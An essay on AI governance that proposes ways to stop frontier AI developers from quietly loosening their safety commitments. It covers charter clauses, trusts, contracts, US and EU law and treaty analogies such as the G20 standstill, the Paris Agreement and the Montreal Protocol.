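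The clause should also set a minimum that no signatory may go below. If the minimum were 14 days, Larkfield and Penhale could drop no lower than that, and Ostler would have to rise to 14 if it joined. Finally, the relaxation should lapse after six months unless the body finds that Ostler is still lax. When it lapses, Larkfield would return to 20 days and Penhale to 16.

A time limit is less useful here than in trade. Steelmakers can use a few years of protection to modernise, but Larkfield can't solve the problem of a careless competitor by adapting. If Ostler never improves, the body may renew the exception indefinitely, and the minimum becomes Larkfield's actual commitment. Larkfield should therefore choose a minimum it would be willing to defend permanently. To make using the exception more costly, it could also pay whatever it saves on testing to the body that makes the findings.

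### Holding back alone

AI companies and their staff often argue that restraint by one developer achieves little when others carry on, and an escape clause makes sense only if they are right. According to Lawfare, Anthropic warns that a unilateral pause "would change who the front-runner is" but would not produce the wider deliberation that society lacks. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support international tools for setting the pace of AI development.

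Karnofsky adds that a company that paused on inconclusive evidence would probably seem to be crying wolf. He doesn't rule out that pausing alone to sound the alarm might one day be the best option, but he doesn't want a company to commit to it in advance.

Williams and Freund are broadly sympathetic to Anthropic's rewrite, but they think a pause could have credibly signaled that the company took the risks seriously, and could have prompted others to act. A report that calls the risk unacceptable but announces a release anyway would not have the same effect. Another problem is that any company could make the same case against restraint. As Lawfare points out, each might believe that it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going. If they all reason this way, nobody slows down, even though most of them are wrong about being the most careful.

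Events in 2026 tested some of this. At the end of July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that no single company could risk slowing down alone. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. It said stricter security had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) reported that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within a nine-hour span on 12 September.

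OpenAI's example may not be what persuaded the other companies. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) notes that the consensus followed an Anthropic researcher's resignation and dire public warning, and that the companies' proposals depend on mutual action and, to some extent, on regulation. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* likewise calls for collective action backed by government incentives. The episode shows that a leading company can withstand a short pause, but it is little evidence of whether one could withstand a long pause.

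Both sides tend to understate how much the length of the pause matters. A developer that is three months ahead can spend two weeks on safety without giving up its lead, and Anthropic's promise to delay while it has a significant lead relies on this. Protecting model weights against the most capable states might take years, and no developer has a lead that long. The case for an escape clause is therefore strongest for promises that take a long time to keep.

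For Larkfield, those are mainly the promise to hold a model back and the length of outside testing. Even for these, the clause should apply only to misuse, where a rival's unguarded model may make Larkfield's caution less useful, and not to signs that a model might escape control. It shouldn't cover filters and security that already work, because dropping them would save some money but do little to protect Larkfield's position. It shouldn't cover the risk report either, because outsiders would need the report to tell whether Larkfield was abusing the exception.

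## Making a company's clause binding

Larkfield now has a schedule, a correction procedure and a narrow exception for careless rivals, but its board could quickly vote to repeal all three. Viet Nam can't do the same with its commitment on the rail freight cap, because foreign investors can take the government to arbitration over it. For a company's clause to bind, the company has to make the promise to someone outside management who has both a reason to object to a loosening and the power to stop it.

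### What Anthropic's trust can block

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is the best-known attempt to create such a holder. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees whom the company has tried to insulate from any financial interest in its success. The Trust owns a special class of shares, Class T, that lets it elect and remove directors. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the original plan, under which the Trust would elect one of five directors at first and eventually three.

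The Trust has much less power over the safety policy, because the board only has to consult it about changes. Version 3.4 of the policy requires the Trust's approval for some Risk Reports and for Anthropic's choice of outside reviewers, but the board could adopt a new policy that abolished Risk Reports without the Trust's approval.

It could replace the directors who voted for such a policy, but that is a drastic response to a change in one clause. It may also come after the company has released a model under the weaker rule.

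In October 2026, directors elected by the Trust did not hold a majority on Anthropic's board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, LessWrong, 2026) counted seven seats, four of them for the Trust to fill, but one of those four was vacant. That left three directors on each side, with the chief executive entitled to break a tie. The chief executive could therefore have passed a weaker policy over the objections of every director the Trust had elected, provided the other directors agreed. The Trust could prevent this by filling the vacant seat.

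The company's planned public offering changes the balance of power again. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Trust will generally choose a majority of the directors but will have no vote on other matters that go to shareholders. A company owned by the founders will have 50.1% of the votes on those matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. He also thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Outsiders can't fully check how secure the Trust is, because the agreement that governs it isn't public.

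A better design would copy a power the Trust already has. As loops explains, the company's charter prevents anyone from converting the Class T shares into ordinary ones without the Trust's consent. Larkfield could set up a similar trust and write into its charter that no loosening of the schedule takes effect without the trust's consent. A board can rewrite a policy by itself, but it can't override the charter, and a court can strike down a decision that violates it.

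### Customers, insurers and lenders

A customer can make a company's promise binding by writing it into a contract. Suppose a hospital group buys access to Larkfield's model for three years, and the contract includes the five schedule entries as they stand on the day it is signed. The contract then creates a standstill that a court can enforce. If Larkfield later cut its outside testing from 20 days to 10, the hospitals could sue.

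The hospitals would struggle to show what they had lost because of the shorter tests, so the contract should state a remedy, such as the right to leave with a refund. They might also waive the promise in return for a discount, since they mostly care about their own service and the public bears most of the risk of a catastrophe. To prevent this, the contract could give an independent safety organisation the right to enforce the schedule and veto any waiver.

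An insurer could refuse to cover Larkfield unless it kept its filters running. This works for ordinary accidents, because the insurer pays the claims and so wants fewer of them. But the insurer pays only up to the policy's limit. A disaster ten times worse than one that reaches the limit costs the insurer no more, so it has little reason to insist on safeguards against the worst cases.

Lenders can charge a company more interest if it breaks a promise. In 2019 the Italian energy company Enel began selling bonds whose interest rate would rise by a quarter of a percentage point if it missed a sustainability target. It later missed its 2023 emissions target and had to pay the extra interest. Larkfield could borrow on similar terms, with a higher rate if it loosened an entry. Nobody would have to prove a loss, but the lenders would profit from the loosening and would have no reason to prevent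 it. Larkfield might also choose to pay if an early release were worth more than the extra interest.

In trade, promises are often made to competitors. Penhale would have a strong reason to watch Larkfield if both had signed the same schedule. However, companies that agree with rivals to delay products risk breaking antitrust law, so they would need legal advice and perhaps an exemption.

### Investors and consumer-protection agencies

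Investors are entitled to accurate information about a company, but not to any particular safety policy. In the United States, they can sue over a materially false or misleading statement in the documents a company uses to sell its shares. Anthropic would therefore take a serious legal risk if its prospectus described a safeguard it didn't have, but very little if it warned that its safeguards might change.

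Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the company wrote so much about the dangers to shareholders and so little about the dangers to everyone else. He proposes a second prospectus for AI, on the risks to the public. That would give outsiders more information but no right to object. Investors may gain when a company loosens a commitment, if doing so brings a product to market sooner, and they would then have no loss to sue over.

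Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. Under Delaware law, shareholders can sue over this balance, but members of the public cannot. In a listed company, the shareholders who sue need to own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Courts defer to directors who made an informed and disinterested decision, unless no person of sound judgement would have approved it. This deference would probably protect a board that dropped a safeguard after reading a serious memo about competition.

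The US Federal Trade Commission has broader powers, because it can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without owning shares or signing a contract. It has used them against a company that loosened a published promise. Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading courses, had promised not to rent out its customers' personal data. It rented the data out and then rewrote its privacy policy to allow it. In 2004 the Commission charged that it was unfair to apply the new policy to data customers had provided under the old one. Gateway settled and gave up the $4,608 it had earned.

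The Gateway case resembles Viet Nam's trial period, in which investors who had acted on a liberalisation kept its benefits. But the Commission did not stop Gateway from offering looser terms to new customers. An AI company might well be deceiving people if it secretly skips a promised test, but it is much harder to accuse of deception if it openly announces weaker tests for its next model.

### What the law requires when a policy changes

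California, New York and the EU have each given safety policies some legal force. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the main duties in California's SB 53 apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue whose models exceed the law's compute threshold. These developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it, so breaking a published framework can now be illegal. They also may not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance, according to ZwillGen, another law firm.

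New York's RAISE Act is similar. Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they are meeting their duties under the AI Act. The revision rules compare as follows.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular review | Every year | Every year | At least every 12 months |
| After a material change | Publish the new text and a justification within 30 days | Publish the new text | Record how and why the text changed, and send the update to the EU's AI Office within five business days |
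| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027, as New York's governor announced on signing it | Fines under the AI Act from August 2026 |
| Permission needed to loosen | No | No | No |

California's SB 53 gives a company 30 days after a change to publish its reasons, so the company can release a model under the weaker commitment before explaining it. Larkfield could cut its outside testing from 20 days to 15 on 31 May, release a model on 1 June, and publish its reasons on 30 June. SB 53 sets no standard for those reasons. As Zhu points out, it also doesn't define a "material modification", so Larkfield would decide for itself whether it had to explain the change at all.

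The maximum fines differ greatly. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, so the company took in the equivalent of California's maximum fine for one violation about every eight minutes. At that rate, 3% of a year's turnover would be about $2 billion.

The EU also comes closest to having a substantive floor. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, regardless of what they commit to in their own frameworks. If a revision left a serious risk without adequate safeguards, the European Commission could object even if the company had filed the right paperwork. But the Commission would have to show that the new safeguards were inadequate, and weaker safeguards can still be adequate. Enforcing a standstill clause would only require comparing the new text with the old.

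Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because it relies on disclosure, which the company's endorsement contrasted with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of an earlier Californian bill. The company has a point, since a legislature that wrote today's tests into law would soon need to change them. A rule about revisions could avoid that problem by letting the company choose its commitments and regulating only how it weakens them.

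Federal law could remove even the state duties. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. On 20 March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override such laws. Gallagher notes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the White House proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks to replace them. Neither the order nor the recommendations could repeal SB 53 by themselves, and the National Law Review later listed the law's framework duties as in effect. A company that wants its clause to outlast a federal override should also put it in its charter and contracts.

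### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A duty to comply with a framework also depends on who interprets it. In February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated High for cybersecurity. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, which tracks AI companies' policies, argues that this rating should have triggered OpenAI's safeguards against misaligned models.

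OpenAI said in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the safeguards that go with the rating. On page 29 it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. It argued that the framework was "ambiguous" and that it had meant the misalignment safeguards to apply only if a model could also work autonomously over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure.

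Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded that the wording was unambiguous. Even if they were wrong, OpenAI's reading made the duty depend on something the company could not test, so showing that the duty had arisen would be very hard.

OpenAI released the model based on its own interpretation of its commitment, and no independent body had the power to rule on that interpretation first. The United States had to defend its interpretation of its gambling commitment before an outside panel, and it lost.

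California's attorney general can sue a company after a release. But SB 53 makes an exception for false statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A company with a plausible reading of an unclear rule could rely on this exception if the state accused it of misleading the public about its compliance.

Other companies have also relied on generous readings of their policies. In August 2025 xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a particular test. A week later, according to Gallagher, it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, arguing that the limit did not apply to coding models. Google had promised to run new evaluations if performance increased materially. In February 2026 it updated a reasoning mode, which then scored 84.6% on a test where the earlier model had scored 31.1%. When Gallagher's group asked about evaluations, Google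 first said that the earlier model's evaluations applied, and later that it had run additional ones.

Under an old rule of contract law, an ambiguous term is read against the party that wrote it. A safety clause could apply the same principle by requiring the company to follow the stricter reading until someone independent decides. This would also give the company a reason to write clearly, because it would no longer benefit from vagueness.

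### A duty to list every change

Zhu proposes that the law require companies to list each material change to a commitment and state whether it tightens or loosens the commitment, in a form that readers can check against the text. In its changelog, Microsoft described one edit as "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". Under Zhu's rule, it would have had to say that discussions of the framework were moving from every six months to every twelve, and that this loosened the commitment.

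The existing duty to explain changes doesn't seem to have made them easier to identify. Zhu compared three revisions from before SB 53 took effect with five from after. By the strict standard, companies failed to identify 60% of the changes in the earlier revisions and 67% in the later ones. Eight revisions by different companies are far too few to show that the law made matters worse, but they provide no evidence that it helped.

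Listing changes would take a company very little work. Even for Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, the list would have been much shorter than the explanation the company published. The EU's AI Office already receives each signatory's updates, so it could also start comparing them and listing the changes itself immediately.

The law should require both a redline and a labelled list of changes, because a redline shows every edit without marking which ones matter. Zhu suggests that a redline would satisfy the duty automatically, but a company could then technically comply while burying one important deletion among a hundred punctuation corrections. The redline for Anthropic's version 3.1 marked fifteen passages, six of them editorial. Neither it nor the accompanying notes gave the direction of two of the five material changes.

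A company would also have to classify its own changes, and it would have an incentive to call a mixed change a clarification. Regulators could adopt Zhu's rule that a mixed change counts as a loosening. A false label would then be a false statement about the framework, which a regulator could at least prove by comparing the old and new versions.

A complete list still wouldn't forbid anything. It would tell customers, trustees and regulators when to use whatever powers they have.

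### The binding text and the better text

Making a policy enforceable gives a company a reason to put less in it. In a post shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic announced that a new Frontier Compliance Framework would serve as its framework under the law, while its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its "voluntary safety policy". The company also wrote that the law would prevent developers from "quietly" abandoning their commitments.

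| | Frontier Compliance Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Anthropic must comply with it | Voluntary |
| Risks | Includes cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear weapons | Has dropped all three since February 2026 |
| Safeguards | Risk tiers with no binding safeguards attached, in Gallagher's assessment | At least the current protections for chemical and biological weapons, among others |
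| Earlier versions | Withdrawn | Still on the company's website |

The compliance framework covers more kinds of risk than the voluntary policy but commits Anthropic to less on each. The difference between the two is binding overhang, like the gap between Brazil's tariff ceilings and the tariffs it charges. Anthropic could weaken much of the voluntary policy without affecting its legal duties. In February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, it removed the policy's promise to pause, and the law's duty to justify changes didn't apply because it covered only the compliance framework.

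Anthropic changed that document a week later. Its changelog, which Zhu reproduces, has one sentence about revising the tiers in all four risk categories "to better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments". Because the first version has been withdrawn, outsiders can't tell whether the revision loosened any of the tiers. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that commitments can't disappear quietly.

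On 8 July, Anthropic loosened the threshold for automated AI research in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. On 24 July, it changed the corresponding tier in its legally binding compliance framework to match. A standstill clause would have prevented the second change.

Microsoft's move to less frequent discussions may be another case of the law leading a company to weaken its promise. Microsoft cited its regulatory obligations, and the new interval is the longest that the EU Code allows between reviews. The law did not require the change, but it may have made the longer interval look acceptable.

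None of this proves that enforceability caused the weaker promises. Anthropic gave competition as its main reason for the February rewrite, and it says that a separate voluntary policy lets it go beyond what the law requires. If SB 53 had covered the Responsible Scaling Policy itself, the company might have cut that document down, and the public would have lost the more detailed text. But OpenAI kept its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of the governance document it wrote for its legal obligations, so companies don't have to separate their voluntary policies from their legal documents.

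The law also partly covers the voluntary policy. According to ZwillGen, SB 53's ban on misleading statements applies to statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. Anthropic may change its voluntary policy whenever it likes, but it would take a legal risk by falsely claiming to follow it.

Gallagher thinks someone other than the companies should write the minimum standards. The model is American accounting, in which an expert non-profit writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees it. Gallagher also cites a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark for the government to set the outcomes and license competing private bodies to work out the methods. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, argues that SB 53 is right not to be prescriptive because the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. An expert body would partly answer this objection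 because it could revise its standards faster than a legislature could. It would also be a natural choice to rule on disputes and appoint the reviewers that Larkfield's correction procedure needs.

Until such a body exists, Larkfield can at least use a single text as both its schedule and the framework it files under SB 53. It would probably promise less in that text than it does in practice. That is acceptable if the floor is useful, and Larkfield can publish its stricter current practice separately, as some RCEP countries do with their transparency lists.

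### Wording for Larkfield's charter

Anthropic uses the same procedure to tighten its policy as to loosen it. Larkfield could make loosening harder than tightening. The wording below assumes that Larkfield has set up a trust that elects four of its seven directors, and that it puts these terms in its charter.

1. A change loosens an entry if it takes any part of that entry below its floor, or if nobody can tell whether it does.
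2. The chief executive may adopt a stricter practice at any time. Only the board may raise a floor, by a simple majority and after any trial that the schedule requires.
3. A loosening takes effect only if the outside reviewers have approved it, five directors have voted for it and the trust has consented in writing.
4. Larkfield must publish notice of a loosening at least 90 days before it takes effect. The notice must quote the old and new words of every change and give its direction.
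5. The reviewers may unanimously shorten the notice to seven days if keeping the old entry would itself endanger people.
6. If an entry has two reasonable readings, Larkfield must follow the stricter one until the reviewers decide between them.
7. No loosening may take effect while a seat that the trust fills is vacant.
8. The trust may ask a court to enforce these terms, and so may any customer whose contract includes the schedule.
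9. A change to these terms is itself a loosening.

The last term matters most. Without it, the board could abolish the 90-day requirement and weaken the schedule the next day. The seventh term covers vacancies like the one Anthropic had in October 2026. The third prevents either the trust's four directors or the other three from loosening an entry on their own.

Suppose Larkfield again wants to cut its outside testing from 20 days to 15 before releasing a model on 1 June. It would now have to publish the change by 3 March and convince the reviewers that 20 days had been a mistake. If it wanted to test for 25 days instead, the chief executive could order that on 31 May and return to 20 days for the next model, because the floor would still be 20 days.

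These terms would block the temporary exception for careless rivals unless the clause sets out a separate procedure for it. The outside body's finding about the rival could replace the reviewers' approval, and the commitment should return to its old level automatically when the exception ends.

These rules will make directors more cautious about raising a floor, because they know it will be hard to lower again. The trial period reduces this caution, as does letting the chief executive improve practice without binding anyone. A trust with a veto could misuse it, for instance by blocking a sensible correction because its members fear criticism. The charter could require the trust to publish its reasons for any refusal, but if the company could easily override the veto, it would no longer protect the floor.

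Larkfield's owners could still avoid the clause by selling the model weights to a new company with an ordinary charter and continuing the business there. The charter and the customer contracts should therefore forbid Larkfield to transfer its weights to any company that hasn't adopted the same terms.

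## Using the clauses in pledges and treaties between states

Larkfield's charter binds only Larkfield. A government could hold every developer on its territory to the same floor, but developers elsewhere would not be bound by it, and the government might later lower the floor to help its own companies compete. An agreement between governments would address both problems if the governments kept it. Governments have made similar promises about trade, climate and the ozone layer, and some have lasted much better than others.

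### What companies and governments have agreed on AI

In May 2024, sixteen companies accepted a common set of voluntary promises at a summit in Seoul, the closest thing to an international commitment on frontier AI. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which AGORA reproduces in its database of AI policies, commits each company to publishing a safety framework before the next summit. The framework would set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, and the company would not develop or deploy a model if nothing could keep the risk below them.

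The clause on revision is much weaker. It lets the companies' "approaches" to all eight numbered promises "evolve", as long as the companies publish the changes and their reasons. The eight include the promise to halt, so a company could arguably drop even that if it publicly explained why. Only three broad outcomes stay fixed, one of which is managing risks effectively.

Four more companies joined later. METR counted twelve safety policies in 2025, including ten from the original sixteen signatories but none from Mistral AI of France or Zhipu.ai of China. Publishing a framework was also easier than explaining changes to it. xAI, one of the sixteen, did not explain its four revisions, which looks like a plain breach of the promise to give reasons, but the text gives nobody the power to act on a breach.

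Governments also made a commitment in Seoul, where 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Later summits produced no such thresholds. In Paris in February 2025, the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign even the general declaration. In New Delhi a year later, more than 80 countries endorsed a non-binding declaration, and companies promised to share data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages.

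The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual dialogue between governments in August 2025. The panel may summarise evidence but not prescribe policy. It could still be useful, because any agreement that tightens over time needs someone to assess the science.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, pledged in December 2024 to assess their models before release and keep testing them afterwards. Five more signed an updated version in July 2025. That month the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a model framework with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. Chinese and Western developers could therefore probably agree on the form of a schedule, though not necessarily on the figures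 in it.

### The G20's promise not to raise barriers

In November 2008, during the financial crisis, leaders of the G20, a forum of large economies, made a standstill pledge not to raise new barriers to trade or investment for twelve months. They extended it the following April. A draft of the extension, quoted by the Center for Global Development, applied the pledge even "within existing WTO limits". Under that wording, governments could not use their binding overhang.

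VoxEU's *Trade and London Summit outcome* suggested two ways the pledge might work. Each government would hold back because the others did, under an implicit threat of retaliation. Politicians who opposed a new tariff at home could also point out that their leader had promised not to introduce one.

Governments began breaking the promise almost immediately. By the London summit in April 2009, the World Bank had found 47 restrictive measures in 17 of the G20 countries. In late 2014, according to tralac's *WTO report says restrictive trade measures continue to rise in G-20 economies*, WTO monitors counted 1,244 such measures since the start of the crisis, of which governments had removed only 282. The monitors still thought the response to the crisis had been much less protectionist than people had feared.

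T20 Argentina's *Mend It, Don't End It* is harsher, accusing G20 members of routinely violating the pledge. It estimates that by March 2018, more than 80% of the group's goods exports were competing against trade distortions introduced since the first pledge. Excluding export-related distortions lowers the figure to 30%. Both figures are defensible because the G20 had no schedule defining what counted as a barrier.

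The pledge disappeared from the G20 leaders' declaration in 2018 because the United States resisted it, according to Diplomatic Courier's *G20 Slip on Trade Protectionism Calls for Agenda-Setting Reforms*. The monitoring continued, and in 2025 the WTO, OECD and UNCTAD were still reporting on what G20 governments did (*Joint Summary on G20 Trade and Investment Measures*, 2025).

It is hard to know how many tariffs the pledge prevented, because legally binding ceilings and companies that depended on imported parts also gave governments reasons not to raise them. I doubt a similar pledge on AI would stop a government determined to loosen its rules. But counting changes takes little work, and a body could start listing every loosening of a national AI rule before governments had promised anything.

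### A promise that needed renewing

In May 1998 WTO members agreed to continue their practice of not charging customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as downloaded films. *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (Jose, 2026) traces this moratorium to its end in March 2026.

Members had to renew it by consensus, usually at conferences about two years apart. It lapsed after the 1999 and 2003 conferences failed over other matters, and members later restored it. Nobody could bring a WTO dispute over a breach, yet no member ever charged such duties. Jose thinks the practical difficulty of collecting them probably mattered more than the promise.

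The promise cost governments little in 1998, when people traded few products digitally. As that trade grew, several developing countries came to believe the moratorium was reducing their tax revenue and their freedom to regulate. Each renewal also gave them something to bargain with. In 2022 members added an expiry date, and in 2024 they set a new one without mentioning further renewal.

When WTO ministers met in Cameroon in March 2026, the United States wanted to extend the moratorium to the end of 2030, while Brazil and Türkiye wanted a two-year extension. According to the US trade representative's office (*Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference*, 2026), 164 members supported the longer extension. Brazil and Türkiye blocked it, and the moratorium expired even though both sides wanted to extend it.

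Türkiye said in May that it would no longer block a temporary extension. But the WTO's General Council ended a meeting in October without deciding on the moratorium, Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reports.

Smaller groups have partly replaced it. Sixty-seven members are putting into effect an e-commerce agreement that permanently bans such duties among themselves, and 23 members made a similar promise from 8 May. The WTO has not adopted the larger agreement as its own. According to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is 'overloaded'* (2026), the United States criticised the WTO's director-general for agreeing to act as the agreement's official keeper, while the EU defended her.

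An AI standstill with an expiry date would have the same weakness, and it would probably be worse. A country gives up nothing by accepting a limit on training while none of its companies can reach that limit, but it gives up a great deal once they can. The safer design is a promise that continues unless members agree to end it, with a procedure for correcting mistakes.

### Climate pledges that have to improve

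The 2015 Paris Agreement goes further than a ratchet because it requires progress. Under Article 4, countries submit a new climate pledge every five years, and each pledge "will represent a progression" beyond the last. A country may also change its pledge early to make it more ambitious.

Lawyers disagreed about whether this wording created a duty. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, advised that it does. The court said that successive pledges must become more demanding and that countries do not have complete discretion over the content of their pledges. The opinion is not binding, but people who sue their governments over climate policy can cite it in national courts.

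No international body can reject a pledge that falls short, as Brazil's did in 2020 after its baseline shifted. Countries also often submit their pledges late. Fewer than 20 of the 195 parties met the February 2025 deadline for the latest round.

There has been modest progress. Late in 2025, the UN Environment Programme estimated that the world would warm by 2.3 to 2.5°C this century if countries carried out their pledges in full, compared with 2.6 to 2.8°C in its estimate a year earlier. About 0.1°C of the improvement came from a change in method. The Programme estimated warming of 2.8°C under the policies countries had in place.

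Like a ratchet, the rule gives a country a reason to pledge little at first. It would also be harder to apply to AI thresholds than to emissions, because the thresholds have no common unit like tonnes of carbon dioxide.

### How the Montreal Protocol tightens its limits

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which controls chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, has the best record of these agreements. Its method for tightening its controls is the one most worth copying.

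At first, industrialised countries had to halve their use of the main CFCs, the gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the century. In 1990 the parties agreed to phase them out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. Developing countries got more time and a fund to help them pay for substitutes.

The parties could move this quickly because the Protocol distinguishes between *adjustments* and *amendments*. An adjustment changes the limit or the date for a chemical already on the list. After a scientific assessment, the parties try to agree on the change by consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes majorities of both developing and industrialised countries. The change then binds every party about six months after official notification, including those that voted against it. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment,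 which binds only the countries that ratify it. Governments agreed in 2016 to add HFCs, for example, and the United States ratified that amendment in 2022.

The Protocol also allows exceptions. After the phase-out date, countries could still get permission to use CFCs in asthma inhalers until manufacturers had an alternative. In 2018, atmospheric scientists reported unexpected emissions of a banned CFC. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions fell.

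| Promise | What happens if members can't agree | Record |
|---|---|---|
| G20 standstill | The pledge drops out of the declaration | Frequent breaches, and gone by 2018 |
| E-commerce moratorium | The promise expires | No duties charged, but expired in 2026 |
| Paris pledges | Each country's last pledge stands until its end date | Slow progress |
| Montreal limits | The existing limits continue | Nearly all the listed ozone-depleting chemicals phased out |

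The default was less decisive than it looks in the table. The Montreal Protocol also benefited greatly from chemical companies finding substitutes at an acceptable price, whereas an AI developer told not to train a more capable model has no obvious substitute to sell.

### When a powerful country ignores its ceilings

Tariff ceilings are legally binding and easy to check. In 2025 and 2026 the United States exceeded them anyway.

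The United States had almost no room to raise tariffs lawfully. The WTO's *United States of America* gives an average ceiling of 3.4% and an average applied tariff of 3.3% in 2022. *Trump Readies New Tariff Hikes for Dozens of Countries* (Rainey, 2026) gives an estimate that the average US tariff was about 12% by November 2026 and that new tariffs would take it back above 14%. *The Trump Tariffs, Round IV* (Krugman, 2026) puts the effective rate at only about 7%, after exemptions and importers' workarounds. These averages weight products differently from the WTO's, but even the lowest is about twice the average ceiling.

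Mavroidis (2025), a specialist in WTO law, concludes that the tariffs break both the ceilings and the rule against discriminating between members. China, Canada and Brazil filed complaints. But the WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear cases since 2019 because the United States blocked appointments to it. A country that loses before a panel can therefore appeal "into the void", and the ruling has no legal force while the appeal is pending. The United States did this with the rulings against its earlier steel tariffs and, according to South Centre's *IRA Panel Ruling and the Crisis of WTO Reform* (2026), again in 2026 with a ruling on clean-energy tax credits.

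Most governments did not retaliate together either. Mavroidis describes how they hurried to Washington to negotiate separate deals.

The US Supreme Court did more when it ruled in February 2026 that the emergency law behind many of the tariffs did not authorise them. Risvas (2026) points out in *The US Supreme Court Decision on Tariffs* that the ruling rested on American law alone and did not mention the WTO.

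Even that relief was temporary. *Brazil initiates dispute over additional duties imposed by US* (Raja, 2026) summarises Brazil's July 2026 complaint about the duties on its exports. Before the ruling, some Brazilian goods faced additional duties of 50%. A temporary duty of 10% replaced these and expired on 24 July. By then the United States had used another law to impose two further duties, of 25% and 12.5%.

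The rest of the system has held up better. *The Costs of Ignoring WTO Law* (World Trade Institute, 2026) calls the United States a complete outlier and says countries comply most of the time. That is more reassuring in trade than it would be in AI, because Japan and Chile can keep trading under their tariff ceilings whatever the United States does, but if a model built in one country escapes human control, other countries' compliance doesn't protect them. An AI agreement without the United States or China would leave out most of the leading developers.

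The ruling suggests governments should write their AI promises into national law. A court that would not enforce a treaty may still hold a government to its own statute. The legislature can repeal the statute, but only in public.

### Caps that fall and chips that loosen

Several proposals for an AI treaty contain limits that would tighten over time. An open letter in October 2023 called for an international cap on the computation used to train a model, with a procedure for lowering it as algorithms improve. A draft agreement published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in November 2025 would ban training above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. It would also let the limits change as the technology changes.

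A cap on training computation has to fall over time to stay equally strict. Suppose algorithms improve so that developers need half as much computation each year to reach the same capability. After five years, a run of about 3 × 10²² operations would produce a model that once needed 10²⁴. A standstill that kept the cap at its original number would then be about 32 times looser in practice. Adjustments like those under the Montreal Protocol could keep up, but an amendment that every parliament had to ratify probably couldn't.

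*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers putting the rules into the chips. A secure processor on each AI chip would check what the chip was doing and could block work that broke the rules. In the basic design, a few major states or blocs, the *approvers*, must all sign any new set of rules. Each set expires after, say, three months, and the chip locks if its owner doesn't install the next one. A majority of approvers can extend the current rules, so a single state can't shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign.

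Requiring unanimity protects each state from rules designed to hurt it, but it also lets the approver most willing to take risks decide how strict the rules can become.

Aarne and Petrie suggest a ratchet that would let rules become only more permissive. The simplest way to build it is to make updates optional, because owners would then install only those that gave them more freedom. Like a trade ratchet, it would protect businesses from restrictions that governments might want to add later.

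Aarne and Petrie admit that this ratchet is often unsuitable. Governments may prefer to start with loose rules and add restrictions as evidence of danger appears, which the ratchet would forbid. Governments also could not force owners to repair a security flaw.

After a serious accident, governments might agree that advanced AI is dangerous but disagree about how dangerous. It might then make sense to ban all large computing jobs on the new chips and permit one type after another as each is shown to be safe. Better algorithms would still undermine the ban, because smaller jobs that it doesn't cover could do what once took large ones.

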